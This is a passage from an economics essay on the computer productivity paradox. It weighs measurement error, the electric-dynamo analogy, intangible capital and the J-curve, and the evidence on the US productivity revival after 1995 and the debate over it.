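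Baily and Gordon applied both conditions to the errors they had found. Consumers spent only about 4% of GNP on business services and air travel, so even if the error there had grown by 3 points a year, it would explain just 0.12 points of the slowdown. They guessed that further research might raise this to 0.2. They added about 0.3 points for changes in workers' skills and experience, which affect the measurement of labour and have little to do with computers. In total, they accounted for about 0.5 points of a slowdown of roughly 1.6 points. They concluded that measurement errors explained "some, but not much" of the slowdown.

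The expansion of badly measured industries also explains too little of the productivity slowdown. By Griliches's figures, their share of output rose by 18 percentage points between 1947 and 1990. If statisticians had missed 2 points of growth a year in those industries throughout, the shift would have increased the understatement of national growth by 0.36 points a year (18% × 2), about a fifth of the slowdown. Statisticians would have had to miss 10 points a year for the shift to explain all of it.

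Triplett made the same objection and added one about timing. A measurement error that grows because the economy is changing should grow gradually, but productivity growth had dropped abruptly. He doubted that mismeasured services could explain the slowdown, though he thought they might have hidden some of what computers had contributed since.

Better statistics would not always show faster growth. Triplett cited research on cash machines, which cost banks about half as much per transaction as a teller. But customers withdrew smaller amounts and made about twice as many transactions, so the banks saved almost nothing. Any gain had to come from convenience, and one large bank quickly lost many customers when it pushed them towards the machines. Some services had also become worse. Baily and Gordon suggested that the move to self-service petrol stations was an unmeasured decline in quality.

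### The case for giving measurement more weight

Other economists thought measurement mattered more. Brynjolfsson suspected that it might account for "the lion's share" of the gap between what people expected of computers and what researchers had found. Griliches argued that the statistics really had become worse, as the test requires. Besides the shift towards services, he pointed to products that changed faster than statisticians could follow. A personal computer model now lasted a year or less, while officials were still trying to cut the producer price index's revision cycle for some high-tech goods from five years to two.

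He found a similar problem in medicines. A generic drug typically sold for half the original brand's price and took between half and three quarters of the market. Patients paid much less for the same treatment, but the price index treated the generic as a separate product. It therefore recorded no fall in price, and the industry's lower sales looked like lower output.

Issues in Science and Technology offered more direct evidence that the errors had grown, by comparing industries that used computers heavily with those that didn't:

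| Labour productivity growth, % a year | 1960–73 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, heavy computer users | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Other manufacturing | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Outside manufacturing, productivity grew by only 0.9% a year in 1990–96 among heavy computer users, compared with 0.8% among the rest. If computers were as useful in insurance offices as in factories, the statistics for services must have been missing a growing amount of output.

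It is a big assumption, because factories may have made better use of computers, as Roach believed, under pressure from foreign competition. Some of the gain in manufacturing may also have come from making computers, since the computer industry is itself an important user of them. Triplett noted that Stiroh had found multifactor productivity growth falling as computer use rose even in industries such as stone, clay and glass. Output in those industries is not known to be especially hard to measure, and poor statistics for services cannot explain the decline.

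The small size of the computer stock also limits how much growth the statistics could have missed. If computers added 0.2 points a year to growth and 72% of them were in badly measured industries, then missing the entire gain there would have understated growth by about 0.14 points a year. Doubling the contribution of computers raises that to 0.29 points, still a small part of a 1.8-point slowdown. For the hidden gains to be much larger, computers must have produced far more than they cost, or companies must have been building skills and procedures that the accounts did not count as investment.

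## Did the gains have to wait for companies to reorganise?

Computers may also have been slow to raise national productivity because companies had not yet changed the way they worked. David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* made this argument by comparing computers with electric motors. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the motors had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, "four decades after the first central power station opened for business". If computers were following the same path, slow productivity growth in the 1980s was no reason to think they had failed.

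### Forty years of electric motors

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used the engineering journals of the time to trace how factories changed. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

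Manufacturers began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The motor was worth buying because it let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but it didn't change how people worked inside.

In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could switch off a group they did not need, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

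The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also install cranes to move heavy parts, and improve the lighting. Operators had better control over the speed of their machines, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

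Unit drive still took about twenty years to become the usual method. Part of the reason was cost, since it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. Engineers also disagreed about its merits, and in 1926 one at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many purposes. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors. Electricity was not widely available until the utilities expanded. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and by 1919 they bought the power for most of it. Few manufacturers wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread more easily in new plants.

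Devine gives figures for the spread of motors and an index of output per hour in manufacturing, from which one can calculate growth rates:

| Period | Electric motors' share of power for machinery at end of period, % | Growth of output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | under 5 | 1.4 |
| 1899–1909 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 1909–1919 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 1919–1929 | 78 | 5.6 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the share of electric motors more than doubled, yet output per hour grew more slowly than before. In the 1920s output per hour surged, and output per unit of capital rose by about half after falling for forty years, so extra machinery alone does not explain the surge.

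Much else changed after the First World War, so the timing alone does not prove that motors caused the surge. David found better evidence by comparing industries. Across them, the switch to motors on individual machines was strongly associated with multifactor productivity growth between 1919 and 1929.

He also gave an arithmetical reason to expect a delay. A technology that cuts costs raises national productivity fastest when the most users are switching to it, usually around the middle of its spread. David showed that the greatest effect on multifactor productivity growth comes only after the technology has passed the 50% mark. Using Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimates, he calculated that computers provided 0.56% of the services companies got from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, computers had spread about as far through the American economy in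 the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories at the start of the century.

### Did falling prices make computers different?

Triplett did not think electricity was a useful guide, because its price history was so different from that of computing power. In the 45 years after the first commercial computers, the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold, or about 16% a year. Electricity prices did not begin to fall until the fourth decade. The price of electric light did fall by more than 85% between 1883 and 1920, but two thirds of that drop came from better light bulbs.

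He argued that this mattered because price determines what people use a technology for. Mills with water power kept it because it was cheaper than electricity, so electricity went first to new uses, such as factories far from rivers. Computers, by contrast, soon became so cheap that they replaced the old calculating machines almost at once. Companies computerised their most valuable tasks first, then less valuable ones as prices fell further. As a graduate student, Triplett had taken his punched cards to the computer centre and waited his turn, but now he had a computer on his desk that sat idle until he needed it. On this view, companies had already put computers to their best uses, and waiting would bring smaller gains rather than a surge.

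Triplett also quoted the economic historian Joel Mokyr's warning that historical analogies "often mislead as much as they instruct". Mokyr thought them especially dangerous when applied to technology, where change is unpredictable, cumulative and irreversible.

Some economists who were more hopeful about computers agreed with Triplett about prices. A 1999 draft of *Intangible Assets* acknowledges that computer prices had fallen substantially faster than those of any other general purpose technology. General purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

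David answered in 2000 by using a different price, that of computer services, which include software as well as hardware. Daniel Sichel had estimated that this price fell 7.9% a year in 1987–93, compared with 7.0% a year for electric power over 1899–1948. David admitted that comparing such different periods was peculiar. At a similarly early stage, between 1892 and 1902, electricity prices had fallen only 1.3% a year, though they fell 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

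David also compared how fast the two technologies had spread. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of the power for factory machinery, and computers took 18 years to make the same rise in their share of equipment services. He preferred to count only the motors that drove individual machines, which gave almost identical growth rates of 26.2% a year for motors and 26.4% for computers. This match is less impressive than it looks, because he had extrapolated the computer figures from 1992 to 1997 and they include an adjustment for quality, while the motor figures count only horsepower. But even in the first comparison, computers spread only somewhat faster than motors, despite the enormous difference in price.

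David's account of companies' other costs helps to explain why. Owning a personal computer could cost a business about ten times the price of the machine, including support, maintenance and the time people spent learning. If so, a free machine would save only about a tenth of the total. Most of the other costs don't fall when chips get cheaper.

The history of factories also fits Triplett's account less well than he suggested. At Taftville and elsewhere, early motors did replace steam engines in existing mills, and the gains were small because the owners changed nothing else. David saw companies doing much the same when they used personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes.

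But David claimed less for the comparison than many people who repeated it. He thought it showed that 1990 was too soon to be disappointed in computers. He denied that it showed that a surge in productivity had to come, or when one would, and wrote that there was "nothing foreordained" about how a new technology changes an economy.

### What companies needed besides computers

The case for delay would be stronger with evidence from companies that had computers, not just from 1920s factories. Economists therefore checked whether computers brought larger gains in companies that had also invested in training and reorganisation.

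Suppose an insurer puts every customer's file on its clerks' screens but still requires a supervisor to approve each claim. Claims will pile up on the supervisor's desk much as before. If the insurer instead lets clerks settle claims but keeps the files on paper, the clerks won't have the information they need at hand. The insurer may have to make both changes to gain much from either.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for this pattern in American companies, using company data and a survey of managers. They tested whether companies with more of one element also wanted more of the others, and whether companies that combined the elements produced more than the separate effects would predict. In both tests, information technology fitted best with a way of working in which ordinary workers had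 broader jobs, made more of the decisions and often managed their own teams. Both the technology and this way of working also went with more skilled workers. In the version published in 2002, they found that new products and services belonged to the same cluster.

These are associations. A company with unusually good managers might buy computers, hire skilled people and delegate decisions even if none of these made the others more useful. The production results are harder to explain that way, though good managers might also be better at combining the three.

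Reorganisation takes time, so the gains from computers should grow over the years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) tested this in *Computing Productivity* with data on 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in each company's computers with changes in its output and productivity, over one year and over longer periods. Over one year, computers brought a normal return, roughly in line with their cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, used 600 companies and found returns two to five times as large over seven years as over one.

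Comparing changes removes firm effects, since a company's lasting advantages raise its output at both the beginning and the end of the period. But errors in the data could produce some of the same pattern. A 10% error in a survey's measure of a company's computers is large when the stock has grown 20% in a year, but small when it has tripled over seven years. Random errors of this kind push the estimated return towards zero, especially over short periods. As in the earlier studies, companies might also have succeeded first and bought computers afterwards.

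The data allowed comparisons over seven years at most, so the study could not have detected a longer delay. A delay of five to seven years is much shorter than the four decades that electricity took. Each company could see gains within that time while the national figures took decades to show them, because companies start at different times and the national figures include those that have not started. But the company evidence doesn't show that computers needed forty years.

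Complementary investment also helps explain the suspiciously high returns in the early company studies. According to David, most of the apparent excess return on computers disappeared once researchers accounted for reorganisation, training and workers' skills. In 1997, Nathalie Greenan and Jacques Mairesse found something similar in French manufacturing after accounting only for the quality of the workforce.

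### What were the procedures worth?

Economists treat skills and procedures that last for years as a kind of capital, called intangible capital, although they cannot be sold separately. Official investment figures mostly leave it out. David pointed out that the national accounts include the wages a company pays while its staff learn a new system, but do not count what they learn as output.

One way to estimate its value is to look at share prices. Suppose a company owns nothing but ordinary assets that anyone could buy and put to use without delay. Investors should then value the company at roughly what its assets would cost to replace. If V is the company's market value and K₁, K₂ and so on are its stocks of computers, buildings and other assets, then

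V = λ₁K₁ + λ₂K₂ + …

and every λ should be close to 1. A λ well above 1 means that investors see something of value that comes with the asset but is missing from the company's books.

Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, estimated this equation for more than 1,000 American companies over eight years. An extra dollar of computers was associated with up to ten dollars of extra market value, while other kinds of capital had no such premium. Investors could hardly have thought that a used computer was worth ten times its price. Brynjolfsson and Yang suggested that for every dollar of computers, a company might have up to nine dollars of intangible capital, such as trained staff and new ways of working. This would also explain why rivals did not buy the same machines and take the profit, since they would have had to pay for the intangible capital too.

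*Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) developed this work and linked it to the findings about workplace organisation. But the method relies on the stock market to value companies correctly, as *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital* (Cummins, 2005) explained. If investors overvalue companies with many computers, the excess will look like intangible capital. So will the value of a monopoly or a talented chief executive. Intangible capital measured this way is a residual, like multifactor productivity, and it includes whatever else the researchers failed to measure.

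Estimates from later data were also large. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) estimates that intangible capital related to information technology made up about 25% of companies' total assets by 2016. A few "superstar" companies held a disproportionate share of it.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives a formal model of how productivity statistics go wrong when companies build capital that nobody records. Measured productivity is too low while companies are building the capital, because the work uses recorded labour and equipment without adding to recorded output. It rises too quickly later, when the capital helps to produce things that statisticians count.

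Consider a company that can produce 100 units of output a year. It buys a computer system and, for three years, diverts 10 units' worth of effort a year from production to designing new procedures. Its staff and equipment stay the same, and for simplicity the example ignores the cost of the computers. In the fourth year the procedures are ready and add 6 units a year to output, an annual return of 20% on the 30 units the company gave up.

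| Year | Effort spent on procedures | Recorded output | Output including new procedures | Growth of recorded productivity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 0 |

On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like the letter J. It dips because in each of the first three years the company made 90 units of goods and 10 units' worth of procedures, but its accounts included only the goods. The company was no less productive in those years. The apparent 18% gain in the fourth year arose because the company had stopped diverting effort to procedures and was using 30 units of capital that did not appear in its accounts. With that capital included among the inputs, its multifactor productivity did not change.

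For a whole economy, a simplified version of the model gives:

measured growth ≈ true growth − (X/Y) × (growth of X − growth of K) + (R/Y) × (growth of U − growth of K)

On the left side of the equation and in "true growth", growth means multifactor productivity growth. Y is recorded output, K is ordinary capital, X is the year's investment in intangible capital, U is the stock of intangible capital and R is the income that stock earns. At first X grows quickly while U is too small to earn much, so measured growth is too low. Later X levels off while U keeps growing and earning income, so measured growth is too high. Once X, U and K all grow at the same rate, both corrections disappear. Companies may still be investing heavily in procedures by then, but this no longer distorts the growth rate.

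The formula also limits how much of the slowdown after 1973 this error could explain. The error lowers measured growth only while unrecorded investment is a rising share of output. For the error to hide 1.8 percentage points of growth a year for twenty years, unrecorded investment would have had to rise from nothing to about 30% of everything the economy produced.

The effect of computer hardware was probably much smaller than that. Suppose the country's computers were worth 2% of a year's output, and each dollar of computers came with nine dollars of intangible capital. That capital would be worth 18% of a year's output. If companies built it over twenty years at a steadily rising rate, their spending on it would have reached about 1.8% of output by the end and reduced measured growth by only about 0.09 points a year, a twentieth of the slowdown. The J-curve might have hidden much of computers'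 contribution, which was also small, but it can't account for the fall in productivity growth.

The conclusion is different for later years because of software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how much intangible investment accompanied each dollar of recorded investment, then recalculated productivity growth. They found large, ongoing effects for software and smaller ones for computer hardware. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they calculated that counting the intangible capital associated with both would raise the level of US multifactor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

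This correction is large and depends on the same assumption about share prices. It also implies that the official figures had understated growth during the building phase by more than they later overstated it. By this estimate the dip can last for decades, which makes the explanation harder to test.

### What would have counted against the explanation?

People can answer almost any disappointing figure by saying that it is too early to judge. In the worked example, a company that spent three years on useless procedures would also have recorded 90 units of output in each of those years. Nobody can tell investment from waste in the statistics until the expected gains either appear or fail to appear.

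Triplett noted that if companies had not learned to use their computers, the true return was higher than anyone had measured, and they should buy more. But if they had misjudged what computers could do, they had already bought too many. He cited a 1998 Wall Street Journal report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion.

Researchers studied companies to test whether the need to reorganise was delaying the gains. If it was, computers should have brought higher returns over longer periods, and companies that reorganised should have gained more than those that only bought machines. Both predictions held, which is good evidence that complementary investment mattered. However, Brynjolfsson wrote or co-wrote nearly all the studies, and they mostly covered large American companies.

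Early company evidence is also worth taking seriously because a claim that gains are coming is more believable when some users already have them. In the case of electricity, manufacturers were reporting gains of 20 or 30% from unit drive by 1901, about two decades before national productivity surged. Some of the enthusiasm came from people who sold electrical equipment, and nobody had checked the figures against a comparison group, but manufacturers could at least explain where the extra output came from.

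For the economy as a whole, nobody seems to have said in advance how long a delay would be too long. David wrote in January 2000 that he had held his view since 1989 and had yet to see evidence that would change it, but he did not say what such evidence would be. He also thought the gains depended on government policy and companies' decisions, so he could have explained their absence as well as their arrival. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) were more explicit when they applied the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They accepted that optimists would have to revise their beliefs if productivity growth never recovered, but gave no deadline.

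The delay might also have been permanent. Factories could settle into a new layout once they had electric motors on every machine, but companies replaced their computers and software every few years and had to retrain people each time. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt, two Princeton economists whom David quoted, warned in 1997 that the "growing pains change in nature, but don't go away". If they were right, the cost of the next change would keep using up the benefits.

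David could have used his own figures to set a rough deadline for the gains to appear. He estimated that computers provided a little under 38% of equipment services in 1997. At the rate implied by his figures for 1992 and 1997, they would have passed 50% in about 1999. If productivity growth had still been slow ten years after that, the comparison with the 1920s would have looked very weak. US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, slightly before computers reached 50%.

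## What changed after 1995, and what did it settle?

US labour productivity grew about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s and about 2.7% a year from 1996 to 1999, close to the 2.9% rate before 1973. Output per hour doubles in about 44 years at 1.6% growth and in about 26 years at 2.7%.

Economists working in the late 1990s had less encouraging figures, because the government later revised them:

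| Data published in | Growth in 1991–95, % a year | Growth in 1996–99, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1999 | 1.0 | 1.9 (1996–97 only) |
| Early 2000 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Late 2025 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The 1999 figures are averages of the annual rates in the Clinton administration's *Economic Report of the President* (1999). Oliner and Sichel calculated the 2000 figures. The latest figures come from the index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

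The estimate of average productivity growth in 1989–95 rose from 0.89% a year in September 1996 data to 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026 (St. Louis Fed, 2026). Most of the change came in October 1999, when BEA revised the national accounts. It began to count software as investment, having previously left companies' spending on it out of national output, and applied better measures of consumer prices to earlier years. Part of the paradox had therefore been an error in the data, since productivity in the early 1990s had grown about half a percentage point a year faster than economists thought.

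The revision raised the figures for both halves of the decade, so it did not create the acceleration. Even the early 1999 data show growth rising by 0.9 percentage points. But those data included only two full years of faster growth, and the 1.4% recorded for 1997 looked much like the old rate. An earlier surge had also faded, with productivity growing 3.1% in 1992 but only 0.1% in 1993. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) notes that people recognised the surge only once it was well under way.

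### Two thirds of the acceleration

In February 2000 Oliner and Sichel repeated the growth accounting that had led them to call computers unimportant in 1994. They used essentially the same method but added communications equipment and counted custom and in-house software as well as packaged programs.

Computer hardware added 0.24 percentage points to annual output growth in 1991–95 and 0.62 points in 1996–99. Its contribution rose because its share of income went from 1.4% to 1.8% and growth in the stock of hardware went from 17.5% to 36% a year. IT as a whole had contributed about half a point a year since the 1970s, and this rose to 1.1 points in 1996–99.

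Oliner and Sichel also used prices to estimate how much more efficient computer makers had become. If chip prices fall quickly while chipmakers pay as much as before for labour and equipment, the chipmakers must be producing more from the same inputs, or they would go out of business. Intel's profit margin rose from an average of 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99. Profits should have shrunk instead if chip prices had fallen because demand was weak after the Asian financial crisis.

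Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, reached similar conclusions. They too had once found that computers contributed little, and they too kept to growth accounting. They calculated that labour productivity growth had risen by about one point between 1990–95 and 1995–98. Extra capital per hour accounted for 0.49 points and multifactor productivity for 0.63, while a slower improvement in workers' skills and experience took away 0.12. Jorgenson's figures through 1999, in Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, separate IT from everything else and so allow a closer comparison:

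| Contribution to the rise in labour productivity growth, percentage points | Oliner and Sichel | Issues in Science and Technology |
|---|---|---|
| More IT per hour of work | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Greater efficiency in making computers (Oliner and Sichel) or all IT (Jorgenson) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| More of other capital per hour | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Workers' skills and experience | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Other multifactor productivity | 0.43 | 0.26 |
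| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The first two rows account for about two thirds of the rise by Oliner and Sichel's figures and about three quarters by Jorgenson's. Both estimates used official data and nearly the same method, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

The result is more believable because both teams had earlier used this method to reach the opposite conclusion, so they had not picked a new one to suit the boom. Companies were now buying far more computers, and computer prices were falling about 28% a year instead of 15%, so neither team had to admit to a mistake. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh later wrote that economists came to see IT as an important source of growth only after the investment boom of the late 1990s.

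But growth accounting does not test whether computers were worth what companies spent on them. It assumes that they earned a normal return, so the 0.46 points in the first row would be the same if companies had wasted half the money. The waste would instead have lowered multifactor productivity among the companies that used computers. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, multifactor productivity outside computer and chip making grew 0.32 points a year faster than before, which is some evidence against waste.

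Different assumptions can raise the estimated contribution or even turn it negative. Michael Kiley, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve Board, assumed that installing new computers disrupts a company's other work. He calculated that computer hardware had therefore reduced output growth by 0.27 percentage points a year in 1985–98, and would add to growth only once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that Kiley had exaggerated the disruption, because old computer systems also need a great deal of support and training. Another colleague, Karl Whelan, assumed that computers stay fully productive until companies scrap them. He put the contribution of hardware in 1996–98 at 0.82 points, well above Oliner and Sichel's estimate of 0.58.

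The Internet, which many people credited with the revival, was still too small to explain much of it. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost. The savings came to $15 billion, or about 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, they added much less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

### Gordon's dissent

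Robert Gordon of Northwestern University accepted that productivity growth had risen but denied that computers had transformed the economy. In 1999 he argued that all of the lasting improvement came from making computers. Oliner and Sichel pointed out that his numbers no longer supported this after the October revision. Gordon (2000), in *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions*, argued more broadly that the lasting gains were confined to durable manufacturing, the sector that makes computers, telecommunications equipment, machinery and other long-lasting goods. It produced about 12% of private business output.

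Gordon began with the business cycle. When demand rises, companies at first get more work out of their existing staff and hire more slowly than output grows. He estimated that when output grows one point faster than its trend, hours grow only about three quarters of a point faster, so output per hour gains the remaining quarter. The gain is larger at first, until hiring catches up. Output in the late 1990s was growing faster than it could for long. Unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.2%, and the current-account deficit, which reflects how far a country spends beyond its income, rose from 1.5% to 3.9% of national output, and neither trend could continue indefinitely.

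Gordon therefore divided the 2.82% annual growth in output per hour between late 1995 and late 1999 into a temporary 0.54 points and a trend of 2.28%. The trend was 0.81 points higher than in 1972–95. He attributed 0.19 of those points to changes in price measurement and workers' skills, 0.33 to extra computers per hour of work, and the remaining 0.29 to greater efficiency in making computers and their chips. That left none of the increase to attribute to better business methods, or to any wider benefit to the companies that used computers.

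Outside durable manufacturing, trend growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 points after the same adjustments, less than the extra computers alone should have added. Multifactor productivity growth had therefore fallen in 88% of the private economy. More than three quarters of all computers were in trade, finance and other services, so Gordon concluded that Solow's paradox "survives intact for most of the economy".

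Gordon thought the reason was that computers improved much faster than people's capacity to use them. His computer had 100 times the memory of the one he bought in 1983 and ran 60 times as fast, but he could not type or think any faster. He also doubted that the Internet had created many new uses. If it had, companies should have responded to falling prices by buying more computing power than before. Purchases had responded more strongly before 1987, and the response did not increase after 1995. Much online activity replaced television or trips to the library, and companies made some of the investment only to defend market share, as when the bookseller Barnes and Noble built a website to compete with Amazon. Gordon suggested that the greatest benefits of computers lay a decade or more in the past, whereas David argued that the main gains were still to come.

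Gordon disagreed with Oliner and Sichel less than their conclusions suggest. All three credited computer making with about 0.3 percentage points of the acceleration in productivity, and found a substantial effect from companies having more computers. They differed mainly over the growth that computers did not directly explain. Oliner and Sichel left 0.43 points of it in the residual, while Gordon attributed 0.54 points to the boom. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Gordon measured the acceleration relative to 1972–95.

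Gordon's method had an obvious weakness, because nobody can observe the trend of output while an expansion is under way. He chose the trend that best fitted his equation, assuming that the economy could sustain 5% unemployment. Assuming 4.5% would have raised the trend by 0.11 points, more than twice the improvement he found outside durable manufacturing. His finding that computers had yielded almost nothing there is also hard to reconcile with the company studies, though those mostly covered an earlier period and large companies.

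### Did industries that used more IT speed up more?

If computers were raising productivity where companies used them, productivity growth should have sped up more in the industries with the most IT than in the rest. In 1999 Jorgenson and Stiroh had mocked economists who were "patiently awaiting a deluge of spillovers", and in 2000 they found little sign that the benefits of IT were spreading from the industries that made it to those that used it. Finance, insurance and real estate had bought IT heavily but still had slow productivity growth. But an industry's productivity can grow slowly and still be growing faster than it used to.

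Kevin Stiroh, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for such a change in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, circulated in 2001 and published in 2002. He ranked 61 industries by IT's share of their capital in 1995, then compared how much labour productivity growth changed after that year in the top and bottom halves. Suppose growth rises from 1% to 3% among heavy users of IT and from 1% to 1.5% among the others. A boom that helps all industries equally can explain only half a point of the heavy users' two-point rise. The remaining 1.5 points must come from something that distinguishes them from the others, and IT is one candidate.

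Stiroh found that productivity growth had increased significantly more in industries that used IT heavily. Nearly all of the national acceleration came from industries that either made IT or used a lot of it, and other industries made no net contribution. This is the best evidence against Gordon's claim that the gains were confined to making durable goods. Stiroh ranked industries by the IT they already had in 1995, so their rankings could not have resulted from spending the profits of the later boom on computers.

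The test still has limits, because industries with a lot of IT, such as finance, might have gained more than others from the rising stock market. Stiroh also compared labour productivity, not multifactor productivity, so his result does not show that computers produced more than they cost.

### The 2001 recession

Economists could check Gordon's cyclical account once the boom ended. If rapid output growth had temporarily raised productivity growth, slow output growth should have reduced it.

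Output in private business grew only 0.8% in 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private business sector*. If normal growth was about 3% a year, output fell short by 2.2 points. By Gordon's rule, that should have lowered productivity growth by about half a point. Output per hour should then have grown about 1.7% if his new trend of 2.3% was right, or about 0.9% if the trend had never improved. The Bureau's *Labor productivity growth* shows that it grew 2.7% in nonfarm business that year, 4.3% in 2002 and 3.8% in 2003.

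One good year in a recession would have been weak evidence, since companies may cut workers faster than their output falls. Each remaining worker then has more equipment, which raises output per hour even if nothing works any better. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the high productivity growth after 2001 to such job cuts and contrasts it with 1995–2000, when output grew about 5% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity Trends, 2001* (2003) reported that multifactor productivity fell 1.0% in 2001, its first fall since 1991. Current figures show a 0.5% rise for that year, which is still low.

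The years after 2001 provide more persuasive evidence. Labour productivity kept growing by about 3% or more a year through 2004, by which time companies were hiring again, and multifactor productivity rose 2.0% in 2002 and 2.5% in 2003. After the 2008–09 recession, by contrast, labour productivity grew 3.6% in 2009 and 3.4% in 2010 but not at all in 2011. The growth after 2001 lasted too long to be easily explained as a temporary effect of the late-1990s boom. However, this evidence shows little about where the gains came from, so it weakens Gordon's argument about the cycle more than his argument about durable goods.

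### What remained unexplained

By the early 2000s, few economists doubted that productivity growth had risen or that IT had contributed. Gordon noted that Solow himself had acknowledged in print in 2000 that the paradox was obsolete. Economists still broadly accept that IT contributed to the rise. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute the 1995–2004 surge primarily to the United States' role in the global IT industry.

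They had not agreed on why it took so long. Oliner and Sichel attributed the delay to computers being too small a part of the capital stock, but that share's gradual growth explains little of the timing. If the stock of hardware had kept growing 17.5% a year after 1995, hardware would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 1996–99, even at its higher share of income. It actually added twice that, because companies suddenly started buying computers much faster.

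They did so because prices fell faster. According to Jorgenson, competition led chipmakers to release a new generation of chips every two years instead of every three, starting in about 1995. None of the main explanations of the paradox had predicted this. It fits David's account no better than Oliner and Sichel's, since companies that had finally learned to use computers might have become more productive without any change in the chip industry. Both explanations could still be partly right. Cheaper chips may have brought larger gains because many companies had already reorganised, and those gains would appear in the residual that Gordon attributed to the boom.

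Economists also had not agreed on how much of the productivity gain came from using IT. Growth accounting assumed the size of IT's contribution. Stiroh's comparison showed in which industries productivity growth had sped up, but not how much of the gain IT had caused.

Economists were equally unsure whether the gains would last. Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part would. Jorgenson thought that growth prospects had improved considerably but warned that the faster fall in chip prices might be temporary. He also considered the investment boom unsustainable, because hours of work had grown much faster than the labour force. Productivity growth slowed again after 2004.

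### Why did the argument fade?

Interest in the paradox faded before economists had settled these questions. Gordon wrote that faster growth and data revisions had made the paradox obsolete before economists "had satisfactorily explained it". Macdonald, Anderson and Kimbel were less sure that it was obsolete. In *Measurement or Management?*, which came from a research review they had prepared for the British government in 1999, they described the paradox as "not so much resolved as in abeyance".

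Macdonald and colleagues thought the argument ended largely because it had stopped being useful. The business press had covered the paradox eagerly while it was news, but continual criticism of computers was bad for business, especially when technology shares were so expensive. Computer companies preferred to blame managers for disappointing results, which also suited consultants, who could sell advice on reorganisation. They also criticised researchers. Economists could keep refining their measurements and management writers could keep offering remedies, so neither group had much to gain from an answer. Most of the leading work came from a few institutions in Massachusetts, and Macdonald and colleagues thought this had discouraged other approaches.

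Some evidence suggests that the press credited computers with faster productivity growth before the data supported it. After Brynjolfsson and Hitt announced that the paradox was over, a 1994 Business Week article credited computers with "the productivity surge of the last two years". Figures published in early 1999 show that productivity grew 3.1% in 1992 but only 0.1% in 1993, and the lasting acceleration had not yet begun when the article appeared.

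But the motives of journalists and consultants are not evidence of whether computers raised productivity, and Macdonald and colleagues offered no new measurements. They cited a 1999 study in which companies that invested more in IT were less productive, but by then most of the large company studies had found the opposite. They also wrote before Stiroh's test and the 2001 recession, which both strengthened the case that the revival was real. Their account is more convincing as an explanation of why, once productivity was growing again, so few people kept asking what had delayed the gains.

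## How fast did experts change their estimates?

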